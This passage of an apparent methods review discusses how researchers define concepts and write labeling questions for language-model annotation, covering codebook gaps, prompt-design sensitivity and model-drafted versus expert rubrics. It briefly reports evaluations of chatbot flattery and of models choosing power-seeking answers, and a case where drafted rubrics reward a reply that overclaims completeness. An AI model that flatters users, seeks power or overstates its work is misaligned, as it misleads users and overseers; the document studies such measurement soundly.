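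Halterman and Keith report that estimates were unbiased with the complete codebook and became more precise as the model improved. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates stayed biased even when the model made almost no errors. Under the published settings, about 74.3% of the "protests" in the incomplete codebook are peaceful, with an effect of 1, and 25.7% are violent, with an effect of −5, so the expected estimate is 0.743 × 1 − 0.257 × 5, or −0.54. A researcher would conclude that protests reduce the vote against the government, even though peaceful protests increase it.

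However, the simulation makes the omission unusually damaging. Its incomplete labels count every violent event as a protest, although only about 15% of violent events meet the other criteria for one. If the codebook had left out only the rule excluding violence, the labels would wrongly include just that 15%, and the same arithmetic would give an estimate of 0.95, very close to the true effect. The simulation confirms what already follows from the algebra, that corrections can't repair a gap in the definition. In a real project, the harm from a gap depends on how common the omitted or wrongly included cases are, and on whether they differ from the rest in a way that affects the result.

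### How often researchers skip the definition

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, give an idea of how common the problem is. They started with 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. A search for terms such as "GPT" and "language model" narrowed these to 246. Two people then screened them for papers whose authors had prompted a model to assign a number or category to a social concept, which left 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks, nearly all of them labeling tasks.

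In 13 papers, covering 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and didn't define it. One prompt had the model label a post 1 if it was offensive and 0 if it wasn't, and left the model to interpret "offensive". In seven papers, researchers used a dictionary-style definition for one task each. Only three papers, covering four tasks, had prompts with detailed rules for what to include and exclude. One of these tasks was to identify posts expressing solidarity with the writer's own political party. The model was instructed to count praise for the party's views or achievements, but not posts directed at opponents or at people outside politics.

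Validation was often limited as well. The researchers reported none for eight tasks, and for 28 of the other 42 they used only one kind of evidence. Most often they compared the model's output with existing measurements of the same concept, usually made by people. Desai and colleagues point out that relying on this comparison alone can carry an old, poor definition into a new system.

The review shows that undefined concepts are common even in prominent journals. It doesn't show that language models are the cause, because it has no comparison group of earlier studies that used human labelers, and Desai and colleagues also found vague definitions in instructions written for people. They still think vagueness is more dangerous with a model, because human labelers may share professional training or settle the meaning in meetings, whereas nobody can trace a model's interpretation to an identifiable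 group of people. This argument seems right to me, but it isn't a finding of the review.

### People's definitions have gaps too

One objection is that a definition written by people may be no more complete than a chatbot's. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or only describes the outcome. The original labelers reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent labelers with only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Apparently, much of the definition was in the team's training and discussions and was never written into the codebook.

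Tai and Li's response is to look for the gaps and repair them. When a model disagrees with a reference label, a reviewer reads the text and the rule and decides among four explanations:

- The rule is clear and the model applied it wrongly.
- The rule is clear and the reference label is wrong, or similar texts have inconsistent labels.
- The rule is unclear, but a clarification consistent with the existing definition would fix it.
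- The case requires a new decision about what the concept covers.

Only recurring problems of the third kind lead to a rewrite of the codebook. Tai and Li revised the summit codebook and one for political violence in Pakistan, and in both cases the revisions reduced the errors they targeted on texts that hadn't been used for the diagnosis. But the procedure needs reference labels and a settled concept to start from, so it can't supply the first definition.

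A more basic objection is that some texts have no single right label under any definition. Halterman and Keith set such cases aside by assumption, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides evidence that these cases matter. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, models agreed with a researcher on about 89% of texts when the two other researchers agreed with each other, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. The paper recommends reporting a range, counting all contestable texts first as "no" and then as "yes". If 10% of replies were clearly flattering and another 6% contestable, the company would report 10% to 16%. The objection limits how much a definition can settle, but it isn't a reason to do without one, and the paper's recommended procedure still begins with people defining what they want to measure.

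### The cost of expert time

Defining a concept takes time that experts may not have. Halterman and Keith put the traditional process at about six months for the codebook and another six for the labels. They imagine a cheaper project with two weeks for the definition, one day of hand labeling and $10 for the model, but these figures are illustrative.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested ways to reduce the work. Two education experts had written a codebook with 29 categories for what tutors do in online mathematics lessons, then revised it over six months. The researchers had six models apply the first version to 6,595 tutor remarks and picked out those on which the models disagreed most. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then revised that version with different kinds of help from the experts. The accuracy figures measure how well the six models' combined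 labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other remarks.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version, by the experts | not reported | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, partly checked by the experts | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Revised from the experts' answers to the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Revised from the experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
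| Revised by the experts over six months | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

In the last two rows, the model turned a few hours of expert input into a more effective codebook than the experts had written themselves, a result that supporters of model drafting could cite. But the experts did the short exercises after the six months, when they already knew the material and had settled many of the hard cases. The exercises were an efficient way to record those decisions, but the study doesn't show whether three hours would be enough for people new to the data. It also covers only one project with two experts.

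Working alone, the model could identify where the categories were unclear, but it had to guess where the experts would draw each boundary, and its revisions did not improve accuracy. Accuracy clearly improved only when the experts made those decisions, after which the model could do most of the writing.

### Definitions that lower accuracy

Some evidence suggests that a detailed definition can make a model's labels worse, but this objection is much weaker now than it was in 2024. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) removed parts of the codebook on political violence in Pakistan and measured the effect on Mistral-7B, a small open model. With nearly everything else removed, the model did better with the category names alone than with names and definitions. The full codebook still gave the best result, an F1 of 0.53. The models in that study are now obsolete. In *Observational Equivalence*,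 the longer codebook for Cold War advice helped most recent models and hurt only two old, small ones.

Even if the model were more accurate without the definition, it might be relying on a built-in notion of the concept that happens to match the reference labels on these texts but could fail on others. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a model follows the rules it was given.

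Desai and colleagues reply that a definition doesn't have to go into the prompt. Its main purpose is to let people check whether the labels match what they set out to measure. The worked example supports this, since the people who labeled the sample needed the full definition to get 20%, while the model never saw it.

### Drafts that help people decide

The objection I find most persuasive is that people often can't define a concept well until they have seen some attempts at a definition. Their criteria may change as they grade examples, and a poor draft can help by provoking disagreement.

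He and colleagues found some support for this in the exercise where the model wrote questions for the experts. For each category, the questions covered what must be present, what looks similar but should be excluded, and how to treat a remark that does two things at once. Both experts rated the questions 7 out of 7 for raising important distinctions they hadn't considered, even after six months on the project. Checking the model's revisions averaged 5. Both experts also rated answering the questions 7 for being tiring, which made it the most tiring of the three exercises.

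Halterman and Keith accept that models may save time and bring up cases that researchers would overlook. They worry that this help could also make researchers too confident that their definition is complete, though they consider this an open question. The effect probably depends largely on what people ask the chatbot for. A company that asks for a labeling question gets one about excessive praise and may go straight to labeling. If it instead asks what it needs to decide before anyone can label flattery, the chatbot may ask whether to count a reply that confirms a false claim without any praise, and the company then has to decide.

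## The case for comparing several versions of the questions

Suppose the company has decided that flattery includes agreeing with false claims. It could turn that decision into labeling questions in many ways. It could ask about praise and agreement together or separately, in either order, and show the answering model one reply at a time or several. Survey researchers expect such choices to change the answers. In their view no wording is neutral, whether a chatbot or an expert drafts it, so it makes sense to try several versions and see how much the labels depend on the choice. Design sensitivity is how much the labels change between equally defensible versions of the questions or their presentation.

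### Eighty years of split surveys

This view comes from experiments in which researchers divide a survey's respondents at random and word a question differently for each group. Frankovic describes one from 1941 in *Forbid Or Allow?*. In it, 75% of Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied the effects of wording systematically in the 1970s and published a book about them in 1981. Their archived data, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 1984), cover more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys.

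In one of these, 65.8% of Americans said that a person should be allowed to speak publicly against religion. When the question mentioned "the freedom to speak", 71.7% said so. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment in the United States and ten other countries. The effect appeared in the United States and four of the other countries. They explain this pattern by how much people in each country value freedom.

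Some wording effects are much larger. Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, reports that in 1985 about a fifth of Americans thought the country spent too little on "welfare", while about two thirds thought it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Rasinski argues that small changes in wording often change a question's meaning, so that people think about a different issue. If that also holds for labeling, a paraphrase that looks harmless may be a different question.

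Many rewordings don't change the answers. In 1989, 34% of Americans said they would "forbid" a speech by an admitted communist, and 35% said they would "not allow" it. Schuman and Presser called the wording problem "idiosyncratic and probably ineluctable". Nobody can reliably tell from reading two versions of a question whether they will produce different answers.

### Why repeating one version isn't enough

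Several researchers now apply the same thinking to labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats labeling as a process of defining a concept, building an instrument to measure it, and then examining the results for reliability and validity. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a formal model of human labeling:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Y is the label a person gives, and μ is the true label. The other terms are errors that come from the difficulty of the item (β), the person's lasting tendencies (ρ), and passing circumstances such as tiredness (σ).

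We can represent the effect of the question's version by adding a term δ. If everyone answers the same version, δ is the same in all their labels and cancels out when we compare them, so the labelers can agree perfectly even when δ is large. Comparing two versions reveals δ₁ − δ₂, the difference between their effects. The main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't reveal either effect on its own.

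### Five versions for people

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured such differences among human labelers in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. Each version produced three hate speech labels and three offensive language labels per tweet, apart from a few lost to corrupted data.

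| Version | Presentation | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both categories on one screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | Up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | As D, with offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

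Kern and colleagues suspect that Version A is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. It produced the fewest labels of both kinds. People may have selected one category and moved on, or seeing both categories side by side may have led them to distinguish more sharply between the two. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Kern and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels from each version, using BERT, a small language model that was a standard choice for sorting text. They tested the classifiers on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The differences were modest, and no version was best for both categories.

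The classifiers' individual predictions are more revealing. For offensive language, the majority labels from versions B to E agreed with one another with alphas of 0.70 to 0.74, while the classifiers trained on those labels agreed with alphas of 0.86 to 0.90. Training apparently averaged out much of the random disagreement. But the classifier trained on version A agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75. Version A's labels had differed from the others in a consistent direction, and classifiers learn consistent differences.

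The version of the questions also affects testing. Classifiers did no better on test labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from the others, and nearly every classifier scored lower on labels from certain versions. A company that collects its test labels with only one version could therefore misjudge its classifier.

An important gap in the study is that no second group of people labeled with the same version of the questions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between versions would also have appeared between two groups using the same one.

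### Four criteria

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, set up a task force on AI in surveys. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), proposes four criteria for judging a model's work. The criteria require different comparisons when applied to the flattery question.

| Criterion | What to compare |
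|---|---|
| Validity | The labels with flattery as the company means it, including false agreement |
| Performance | The labels with a benchmark, such as experts' answers |
| Reliability | The labels from repeated runs with the same model and question |
| Sensitivity | The labels from reasonable alternatives, such as other wordings or another model |

Rothschild and colleagues put validity first. They argue that without it, a good performance score may only show success at a task that looks like the intended one, as a perfect score on excessive praise would.

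They recommend sampling several prompts and models when using a model to draft questions, because different drafts broaden the options and an expert can read them all before use. When a model labels texts, they recommend testing for variation, but add that different labels aren't necessarily errors, since the differences may come from equally reasonable ways of measuring the same concept.

### Twelve versions for seven models

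Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, applied two of these criteria, reliability and sensitivity, to language models. They reused the 3,000 tweets and held the definitions and basic instructions constant. They varied three features of the task:

- whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, or together with one or the other first
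- whether it received one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence in each label, from 0 to 100%.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 task designs. Seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral labeled every tweet three times under each design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each category.

When nothing changed between runs, the labels were very stable, with a median Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) of 0.91. When the same model worked under two different designs, the median kappa fell to 0.76. Chance differences between runs can't explain the drop, because Reiter and colleagues compared the designs using the majority label from three runs, which removes some random variation. Agreement with the human majority was lower still, at 0.54.

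The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of this range came from the choice of model. On average across the designs, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o mini labeled 39.8%.

The designs affected the models differently. Presenting six tweets at a time raised the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and lowered it by 4.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B. People and models also differed. Judging the two categories together lowered the share labeled as offensive language by 6.0 points for people, but raised it by 2.7 points for models that judged offensive language first. A company therefore can't test its questions on people, or on one model, and assume the results will hold for another model.

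### What the variance ratio means

Reiter and colleagues' most striking figures are that the variance of the estimated share was 76.7 times what sampling alone would produce for offensive language, and 110.6 times for hate speech. Sampling variance is the uncertainty that comes from having only a limited number of tweets:

s² = p(1 − p) / n

Here p is the share of tweets with the label and n is the number of tweets. For hate speech, p averaged about 0.33, so s² is 0.33 × 0.67 / 3,000, or about 0.000074. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.86 percentage points.

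The ratio then adds the variance between repeated runs (r²), between task designs (d²) and between models (m²):

ratio = (s² + r² + d² + m²) / s²

The table gives each standard deviation in percentage points, and the ratio after adding that row to the ones above it.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Ratio so far | Hate speech | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
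| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.23 | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

For hate speech, a researcher who considered only sampling would report a margin of error of 1.7 points, but the margin is 17.7 points when all four sources of error are included.

These ratios depend on the number of tweets, because a larger sample shrinks s² but doesn't change the effects of design and model. With 300 tweets, the ratio for hate speech would have been about 12, and with 30,000 it would have exceeded 1,000. The standard deviations in points are a better guide to how unstable the labels are. The two headline figures treat the model as a random pick from the seven, so the third row is more relevant to a company that has already chosen its answering model.

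Even the third row is an average over very different models. Adding up the published effects for each model, and ignoring any interactions between the three features, gives a standard deviation across designs of about 10 points for offensive language and 9 for hate speech with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the standard deviation is only about 1.5 and 2 points, though 14% to 15% of GPT-5.4's labels still changed between designs. None of the seven models is current, and the study included none from Anthropic or Google, so today's best models may well be less sensitive to the design than the averages suggest.

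The comparison with people needs a similar adjustment, because some of the models' task designs asked for confidence scores and none of the people's did. Reiter and colleagues report variation of 560 to 572 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) across the models' designs, compared with 270 to 331 across the five versions that people used. Across the six designs without confidence scores, the models' variation was 463 basis points for offensive language and 513 for hate speech, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures. The comparison is still rough because the two sets of versions differed in other ways, but it suggests that the effect of a version isn't peculiar to language models.

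Cost is no longer a good reason to rely on a single version of the questions when a model does the labeling. Labeling all the tweets three times with GPT-5.4 cost about $12 when the model labeled them one at a time, or $3 in groups of six.

### Confidence scores

If unstable labels came with low confidence, a company could use one version of the questions and check only the low-confidence labels. Reiter and colleagues found that this works in part. In pairs of one tweet whose label changed between designs and one whose label didn't, the first had the lower confidence 68% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and category. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 reached 93% in both categories. Confidence scores are therefore useful for deciding which labels to look at first.

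Confidence scores can't replace a comparison of versions, because they also depend on the version. Asking for confidence raised the share of tweets labeled offensive language by 2.3 points. Presenting six tweets at a time lowered the average confidence for offensive language by 6.6 points, so a rule such as "check everything below 85%" would select different tweets in the two formats. A low score also doesn't show which way a label would change, and the overall share shifts when many small changes go in the same direction.

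High confidence is also weak evidence that people would agree with the model's label. The average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement was 5 to 6 points when the label was compared with the same model's label under another design, and 16 to 22 points when it was compared with an individual person's label.

### Changing the words

Reiter and colleagues held the definitions and wording constant, so their study measures the effect of presentation rather than drafting. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of drafting. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had two small models use them to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, depending on the prompt. Accuracy was highest with an instruction to examine the meaning of the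 question and identify the type of answer, and lowest with a question about what kind of answer someone would be expecting.

A majority vote over ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% and removed most of the variation. But both models are old, and the two prompts just described gave only the names of the six categories. Some of the variation may come from the lack of definitions, which makes the labels depend more on the prompt's wording.

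Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, report shifts of 12 to 85 percentage points in their demonstrations on business texts when they changed the wording of the concept, the framing of the context, the phrasing of the prompt or the model. They also note that, because labeling is now so cheap, a researcher may be tempted to try prompts until one gives the desired result, and readers who see only that prompt can't tell. Reporting the results from every version would make this much harder.

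None of these studies had a chatbot draft several sets of labeling questions for one concept and then trained a classifier on the labels from each set. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers, but on labels that people gave under fixed definitions. It is therefore still unknown how much a classifier depends on the draft it started from.

### When every version has the same gap

Suppose the company asks its chatbot for three versions of the flattery question. One asks about excessive praise, another about compliments the user hasn't earned, and the last about exaggerated admiration. The answering model labels 11%, 12% and 13% of replies as flattering. These results are close to each other but below the true rate of 20%, because all three versions miss agreement with false claims. In the notation above, each δ contains the same omission, so the omission cancels out when the versions are compared.

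Versions from different sources are a better test. The company could write one itself, ask an expert for another, or have a second model draft one, since different models may choose different categories and definitions. Models may also share assumptions, so agreement between their versions would be encouraging but not conclusive.

A large spread shows that the differences between versions matter, but not which version is right. Kern and colleagues found no clear winner among the five versions they tested and suggest using a mixture. That is reasonable when the versions differ only in presentation, but makes less sense when they differ in what they count. For example, the protest codebooks that Halterman and Keith compared would give different labels to a crowd smashing shop windows. Averaging those labels wouldn't measure any clear concept, so someone has to decide whether violent crowds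 count as protests.

Whether versions are "equally defensible" therefore depends on a definition, and comparing versions works best once people have one. The comparison can also help them improve the definition, because a reply that gets different labels from two versions may be a case the definition doesn't settle.

If a company only wants to follow changes over time, keeping one version of the questions fixed may make its comparisons less exposed to these problems, provided the version affects every period equally, according to Reiter and colleagues. The effect won't be equal if the assistant's next release praises users less but agrees with more of their false claims. Labels from the question about excessive praise will then show an improvement.

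## Whether model-drafted questions match human-written ones

Some researchers have tested whether people write better questions than a model does by comparing the two directly. Comparing several versions of a question doesn't show this. Most of these studies concern rubrics, lists of criteria for judging something such as a chatbot's reply. The criteria are usually yes/no questions, so a rubric is much like a set of labeling questions, except that many rubrics apply to a single request rather than a whole dataset.

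### An early success and its critics

The dispute began with test questions for chatbots. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of these questions, on subjects such as personality, politics and the desire for power.

1. They described a kind of person, such as someone agreeable, and asked a model for statements that this person would agree with and others wouldn't. A second prompt asked for the reverse.
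2. They collected 5,000 samples of each kind.
3. A second model estimated how likely each statement was to have the right label, and they kept up to 500 of each kind with the highest estimates.
4. They asked the chatbot under test whether each remaining statement was something it would say.

Crowdworkers then checked questions from 133 of the sets. They rated the questions' relevance 4.4 out of 5 on average and agreed with 95.5% of the labels. Across the whole study, agreement ranged from 90% to 100% and was sometimes higher than for comparable human-written sets.

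This is good evidence that even the models of 2022 could write relevant questions one at a time. But the crowdworkers judged each question separately, so their judgments can't show what a set leaves out. They did remark that variety was limited and that most questions tested for strong forms of a behavior. The company's question about excessive praise would have passed the same check, since it is obviously relevant to flattery.

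In 2024, other researchers re-examined the sets on risks from advanced AI, in which people had written about a third of the 24,500 questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of the time, chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions on that subject and to 88% of the model-written ones. Across 16 subjects, its answers to the two kinds of question differed by an average of 23 percentage points.

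The human-written questions weren't clearly better, though. Both kinds had faults such as wrong answer keys and missing answer choices, and a model that graded every question for quality scored the human-written ones lower (7.2 out of 10, against 8.1). When the researchers redrafted the questions with a newer model, the gap in answers shrank to two or three points, but only after they had told the model which topics the human-written questions covered. At least part of the gap therefore came from the questions' topics, and checking questions one at a time would miss that.

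### Drafted and expert rubrics on hard cases

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the later comparisons. It contains 1,147 requests, each with two replies, one of which people had preferred. For each request, two experts independently drafted a rubric without seeing the replies, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts into a list of two to ten yes/no questions. The rubrics had to include requirements that a request implies but doesn't state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes for a walking tour for elderly people.

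Seven language models then tried to pick the preferred reply with no rubric, with a rubric they had drafted themselves, and with the experts' rubric. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
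| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the seven models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, because in many of the pairs the worse reply looks better. On average, a self-drafted rubric added about 6 points, and the experts' rubric added another 26. Almost half of the gain from self-drafted rubrics came from DeepSeek-v3.2; the other six models gained only 3.5 points on average.

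Each model both drafted and answered its questions, so low accuracy could come from either step. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The people were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics, but only 61% with rubrics drafted by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83% to 54%. Since people lost about as much accuracy as the model did, the drafted questions must have been the main problem.

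Drafting more questions didn't help. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% as the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their drafts changed accuracy by a percentage point or less. With two of the experts' questions per request, chosen at random, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%. The models' drafts evidently lacked important questions, and sampling more drafts rarely produced them.

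### How a drafted rubric reverses a verdict

One request was for generic Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the format used by MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". The experts considered this impossible. Their rubric and the model-drafted one led to opposite choices.

| | Experts' rubric | Drafted rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether the reply admits that covering all cases is unrealistic, defines what it supports, and implements that part | Whether the reply uses particular tools and design patterns and covers all cases |
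| Reply A converts some queries but claims to handle all | Reject | Accept |
| Reply B explains the problem and converts a defined subset | Accept | Reject |

The drafted rubric required completeness because the user had demanded it, so the honest reply failed for being incomplete. The example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about these particular replies, because elsewhere in the paper Reply B to the same request is a skeleton with the conversion logic left as comments, and choosing it counts as a mistake.

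Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The experts' questions check whether the reply points out the missing rate, asks for it, and avoids guessing. The drafted questions check the arithmetic. A reply that assumes 3% and calculates a total therefore passes, while one that asks for the rate fails because it gives no number.

The same thing happens with requests that a chatbot should refuse. When the request was for graphic sexualized content about a real person, a drafted rubric checked whether the reply included the requested details, but not whether it refused. On the safety pairs, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 33.8% of the time without a rubric, 31.3% to 38.8% with its own rubric, depending on the drafting method, and 95.0% with the experts' rubric. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due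 to chance.

In all three cases, the drafting model turned the request into a list of things to deliver, while the experts first considered whether the request made sense. The question about excessive praise has a similar weakness because it relies on the literal meaning of "flattery" and doesn't address what the company is worried about.

### How much of the gap is the benchmark's doing

The 26-point gap isn't a good estimate for ordinary requests, because the benchmark favors the experts in several ways.

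Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. They kept a pair if the request was complex, if the worse reply was much longer, better formatted or more confident, or if judging the pair required following a chain of reasoning. For that last group, they had models explain their judgments and kept pairs where the explanations contained at least two errors. Selecting pairs partly for model errors will exaggerate the difference between models and people. By comparison, Zhou and Tan's drafted checklists favored the better reply in three quarters of their pairs.

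The expert rubrics also took much more work. Three people contributed to each one, and the team then tested the rubrics on replies from other models. An employee writing questions alone and with less effort might not beat the chatbot by 26 points, or at all.

In the benchmark, five drafting methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' questions, and between 54% and 76% of the drafted questions counted as "hallucinations". Zhang and colleagues use this word for any drafted question without an equivalent on the experts' list, however sensible it is. Two questions are equivalent only if essentially the same replies would satisfy both, so a slightly broader question doesn't count. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each question was, it put 17.9% of the drafted questions and 10.1% of the experts' questions in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most of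 the "hallucinations" were probably reasonable questions that the experts had left out.

Extra questions can do harm even when they are reasonable, because a reply's success on many minor points can outweigh its failure on one that should have been decisive. One of the methods drafted about 15 questions per request, and about 11 of them matched nothing on the experts' list. That list usually had four to six questions, and the remaining drafted questions covered a little under half of them.

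These objections make the exact size of the gap less important, but they don't fully explain it. The experts' lists differed from the drafts and also worked better, since people who used them chose the preferred reply far more often. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may draft better, but the improvement within this group was modest. The gap was 26.7 points for GPT-4o mini and 22.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best drafter of the seven.

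### Can a drafted rubric be worse than none?

All seven models did better with their own rubrics than with none, although Gemini 3 Flash gained only 1.6 points. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) nevertheless warn in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that model-drafted rubrics may be worse than no rubric. Their main evidence is an experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which rubrics drafted by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another collection of paired replies, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

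Both results can be true, because the effect depends on the task and on how the model drafts the questions. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o draft checklists in six ways. Some were longer or shorter than the standard version, others were more specific, and for some GPT-4o critiqued its own draft. Eight models then judged replies with and without the checklists.

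When choosing between two replies, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist. When scoring single replies from 1 to 5, at least seven of the eight agreed with human scores better using checklists drafted one way than using no checklist, and worse using checklists drafted another way. No drafting method was best for every model.

Drafted questions can therefore do harm, as the survey says, but it would be wrong to conclude that they usually do. For someone training a classifier, the nearest equivalent of "no rubric" is asking the answering model for the label directly, such as whether a reply is flattering. This baseline is easy to test on a few hundred examples with expert labels, and drafted questions that can't beat it aren't worth using.

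### How many of the human questions a draft contains

Furuhashi and colleagues also compared 158 drafted checklist questions with 116 human-written ones for the same tasks. By their count, 104 of the drafted questions (66%) had a human-written equivalent, and the drafts covered 67 of the human-written questions (58%). Both figures are well above those in RubricBench.

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, report even closer matches for some tasks. In their test, GER-Eval, five models drafted criteria for judging four kinds of text, and the researchers checked how many could be mapped to the human criteria for the same task. Averaged over the models and two ways of prompting, the share was 88% for replies to instructions, 86% for casual dialogue, 68% for summaries of biomedical papers and 55% for news summaries.

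The three studies differ mainly in what they compared.

| Study | Human criteria | Drafted items with a human match | Human items covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siro and colleagues | Broad qualities, such as coherence | 55% to 88% | Not given here |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | Requirements of each task, such as length | 66% | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Essential requirements, stated or implied | 24% to 46% | 26% to 54% |

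"Coherence" is easy to match because most people and models would list it. The 88% also doesn't measure how many human criteria the drafts missed, so a draft with coherence as its only criterion could score 100%.

The measured overlap between drafted and human-written questions can depend heavily on how strict the matching rule is, so an overlap figure means little without the rule. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) measured the similarity between drafted and physician-written criteria for judging health advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of drafted criteria with no human counterpart was 9% when the threshold for a match was 0.1, and 56% when it was 0.2.

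How good a draft looks also depends on which human list it is compared with. In RubricBench, the experts noticed unstated requirements that the models missed. Furuhashi and colleagues found almost the opposite. The questions that appeared only in the models' drafts often raised relevant points that the task hadn't mentioned, while those that appeared only on the human lists were mostly about the format of the output. This is probably because RubricBench's experts were told to look for implied requirements, whereas the other human lists came from a benchmark for following instructions.

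Matching a human-written question doesn't guarantee that a question is useful, either. Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist questions one at a time and found many whose removal brought a model's scores closer to the human scores. In a sample of these questions that they read, more than 85% seemed perfectly usable, and many had human-written equivalents. Part of the problem was the human scores. The correlation between human raters was 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, so even a good question could move a model's scores away from the human ones.

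In GER-Eval, several models scored dialogue by criteria that Llama, an open model, had drafted, and they agreed with each other (alpha of 0.73 to 0.81). On biomedical summaries, agreement stayed below 0.2 for every criterion drafted by Llama or GPT-4o. But when the models scored those summaries by human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.30 or less. Much of the difficulty on that task was therefore in applying the criteria, whether a model or a person had written them.

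### Questions that read well

In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025) asked 238 Americans and 13 experts to rate two versions of survey statements about political trust. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so the ratings do not compare model-written statements with human-written ones. The first version was its initial draft, and the second was a revision it made after interviewing 50 simulated respondents and reviewing the transcripts.

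The experts preferred the first draft, rating its clarity at 3.61 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the revision. The other participants also found it clearer, though they considered the revision slightly more specific. In one revised statement, "I feel confident" about what Congress will do became "I hold a cautious optimism". Someone could agree with one and not the other, so the revision changed what the statement measures.

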